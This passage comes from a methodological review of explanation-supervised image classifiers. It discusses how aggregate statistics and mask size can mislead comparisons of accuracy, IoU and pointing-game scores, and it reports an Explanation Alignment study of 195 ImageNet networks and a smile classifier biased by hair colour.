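If an explanation loss changes accuracy on five tasks by +1, +1, +1, +1 and −9 points, the mean change is −1 and the median is +1, and accuracy improves on four tasks. If the changes are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +4 and +4, the mean is +1.3 and the median is −0.5, and accuracy improves on only two tasks. The mean is more useful for someone who deploys many classifiers and cares about total errors.

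The median can also hide failures in individual runs. Dembinsky and colleagues report medians over random seeds, and with five runs, two can fail badly without changing the median much.

The stable median accuracy that Faruqui and Dubey found on X-rays could also hide losses, because the median accuracy can stay the same when the median change is negative. If accuracy on three diseases starts at 70%, 80% and 90% and ends at 60%, 80% and 88%, the median stays at 80% even though two of the three classifiers got worse and the median change is −2 percentage points. Subtracting each disease's baseline before pooling would avoid this, and would also keep differences in difficulty between diseases from inflating the spread.

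Counting wins can overstate the evidence. In the RES experiments, four explanation losses each beat the baseline on both tasks, for eight wins out of eight. But these wins depend on only two baselines and two sets of test images, so a single baseline that scored low by chance would produce four wins at once. All seven transformers improved on ObjectNet and six lost accuracy on ImageNet, but the same caution applies because they shared the test images and most of their fine-tuning procedure.

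### Explanation scores and mask size

IoU and EPG scores are even harder to average across tasks than accuracy, because they depend on mask size. A uniform saliency map gets a higher EPG score when the mask is larger, as the COCO results showed. It also gets a higher IoU score, because thresholding it marks the whole image.

Suppose the masks cover 50% of the image in one task and 5% in another, so an even saliency map would have an EPG score of 0.50 on the first and 0.05 on the second. If training raises the scores from those levels to 0.60 and 0.15, the first network puts 1.2 times as much saliency in the mask as an even map would, and the second puts three times as much. But the first has closed 20% of the gap between an even map's score and a perfect score, and the second only about 11%. Neither way of correcting for mask size is neutral, so an average across the tasks would depend on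 which one the researcher preferred.

The highest achievable score also varies across tasks. If a saliency map has 7 by 7 cells and the mask fills half of one cell, IoU can't exceed 0.5 unless smoothing makes the highlighted area smaller.

Fel and colleagues partly address this problem with two reference points, the agreement between people and the score of an average human map. Other studies could do the same, with a uniform map and a central blob as the lower reference points. Readers could then see on each task whether the trained model's explanations scored better than a trivial map, even if they couldn't average the results across tasks.

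### Explanation alignment in 195 networks

The largest attempt to put explanation scores on a common footing dates from 2024. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, proposed reporting agreement with human masks next to accuracy, as one number for a whole dataset:

EA = (1/N) · Σᵢ Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the agreement between the network's saliency map and the mask on image i. It has two versions, IoU and the original pointing game, which gives each image a 1 or a 0.

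They computed both for 195 ready-made ImageNet classifiers, with between 1 and 200 million parameters, using ImageNet's bounding boxes as masks. They made input-gradient maps for all 195 and Grad-CAM maps for the 150 with convolutional layers. IoU depended heavily on the saliency method, ranging from 0 to 0.2 with input gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, so a score of 0.2 would be among the best with input gradients but near the bottom with Grad-CAM.

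Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, but Bang and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly. Input gradients in transformers often highlight rectangular blocks, so the lower score may reflect this block pattern rather than what the network relies on.

IoU and the pointing game ranked the networks in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so either can be used to rank ordinary classifiers roughly. This may not hold after explanation supervision, since Rao and colleagues found that one loss was best for EPG and another for IoU. Some of the correlation could also come from the gap between transformers and convolutional networks, in which case the two rankings would be less similar within each family.

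A network could have high accuracy and low alignment, or the reverse. Alignment on ImageNet also didn't predict how well a network's features worked on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures, with one training example per class. Like the trend across 84 ImageNet networks, these results don't measure how training with an explanation loss affects accuracy.

The score is more useful for finding a suspicious network among similar ones. Bang and colleagues trained two ResNet-50s to recognise smiles, one of them on photographs in which hair colour nearly always predicted whether the person was smiling. On test images with a similar bias, the biased network was slightly more accurate (93.6% against 91.8%), but its Grad-CAM map never peaked on the mouth, while the other network's did in 26.3% of images. On balanced images, the biased network's accuracy fell to 66.2%, while the other's was 92.4%.

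Three networks trained in the same way on the balanced photographs all reached 92–93% accuracy, but their maps peaked on the mouth in 84%, 0.2% and 39% of images. All three scored over 99% when the mask covered the whole skin area. If one had been a baseline and another had been trained with explanation supervision, the difference in mouth scores would have looked like a large effect of that supervision. Measuring changes in explanations therefore requires repeated runs as much as measuring changes in accuracy does, but several rows of the table come from a single run.
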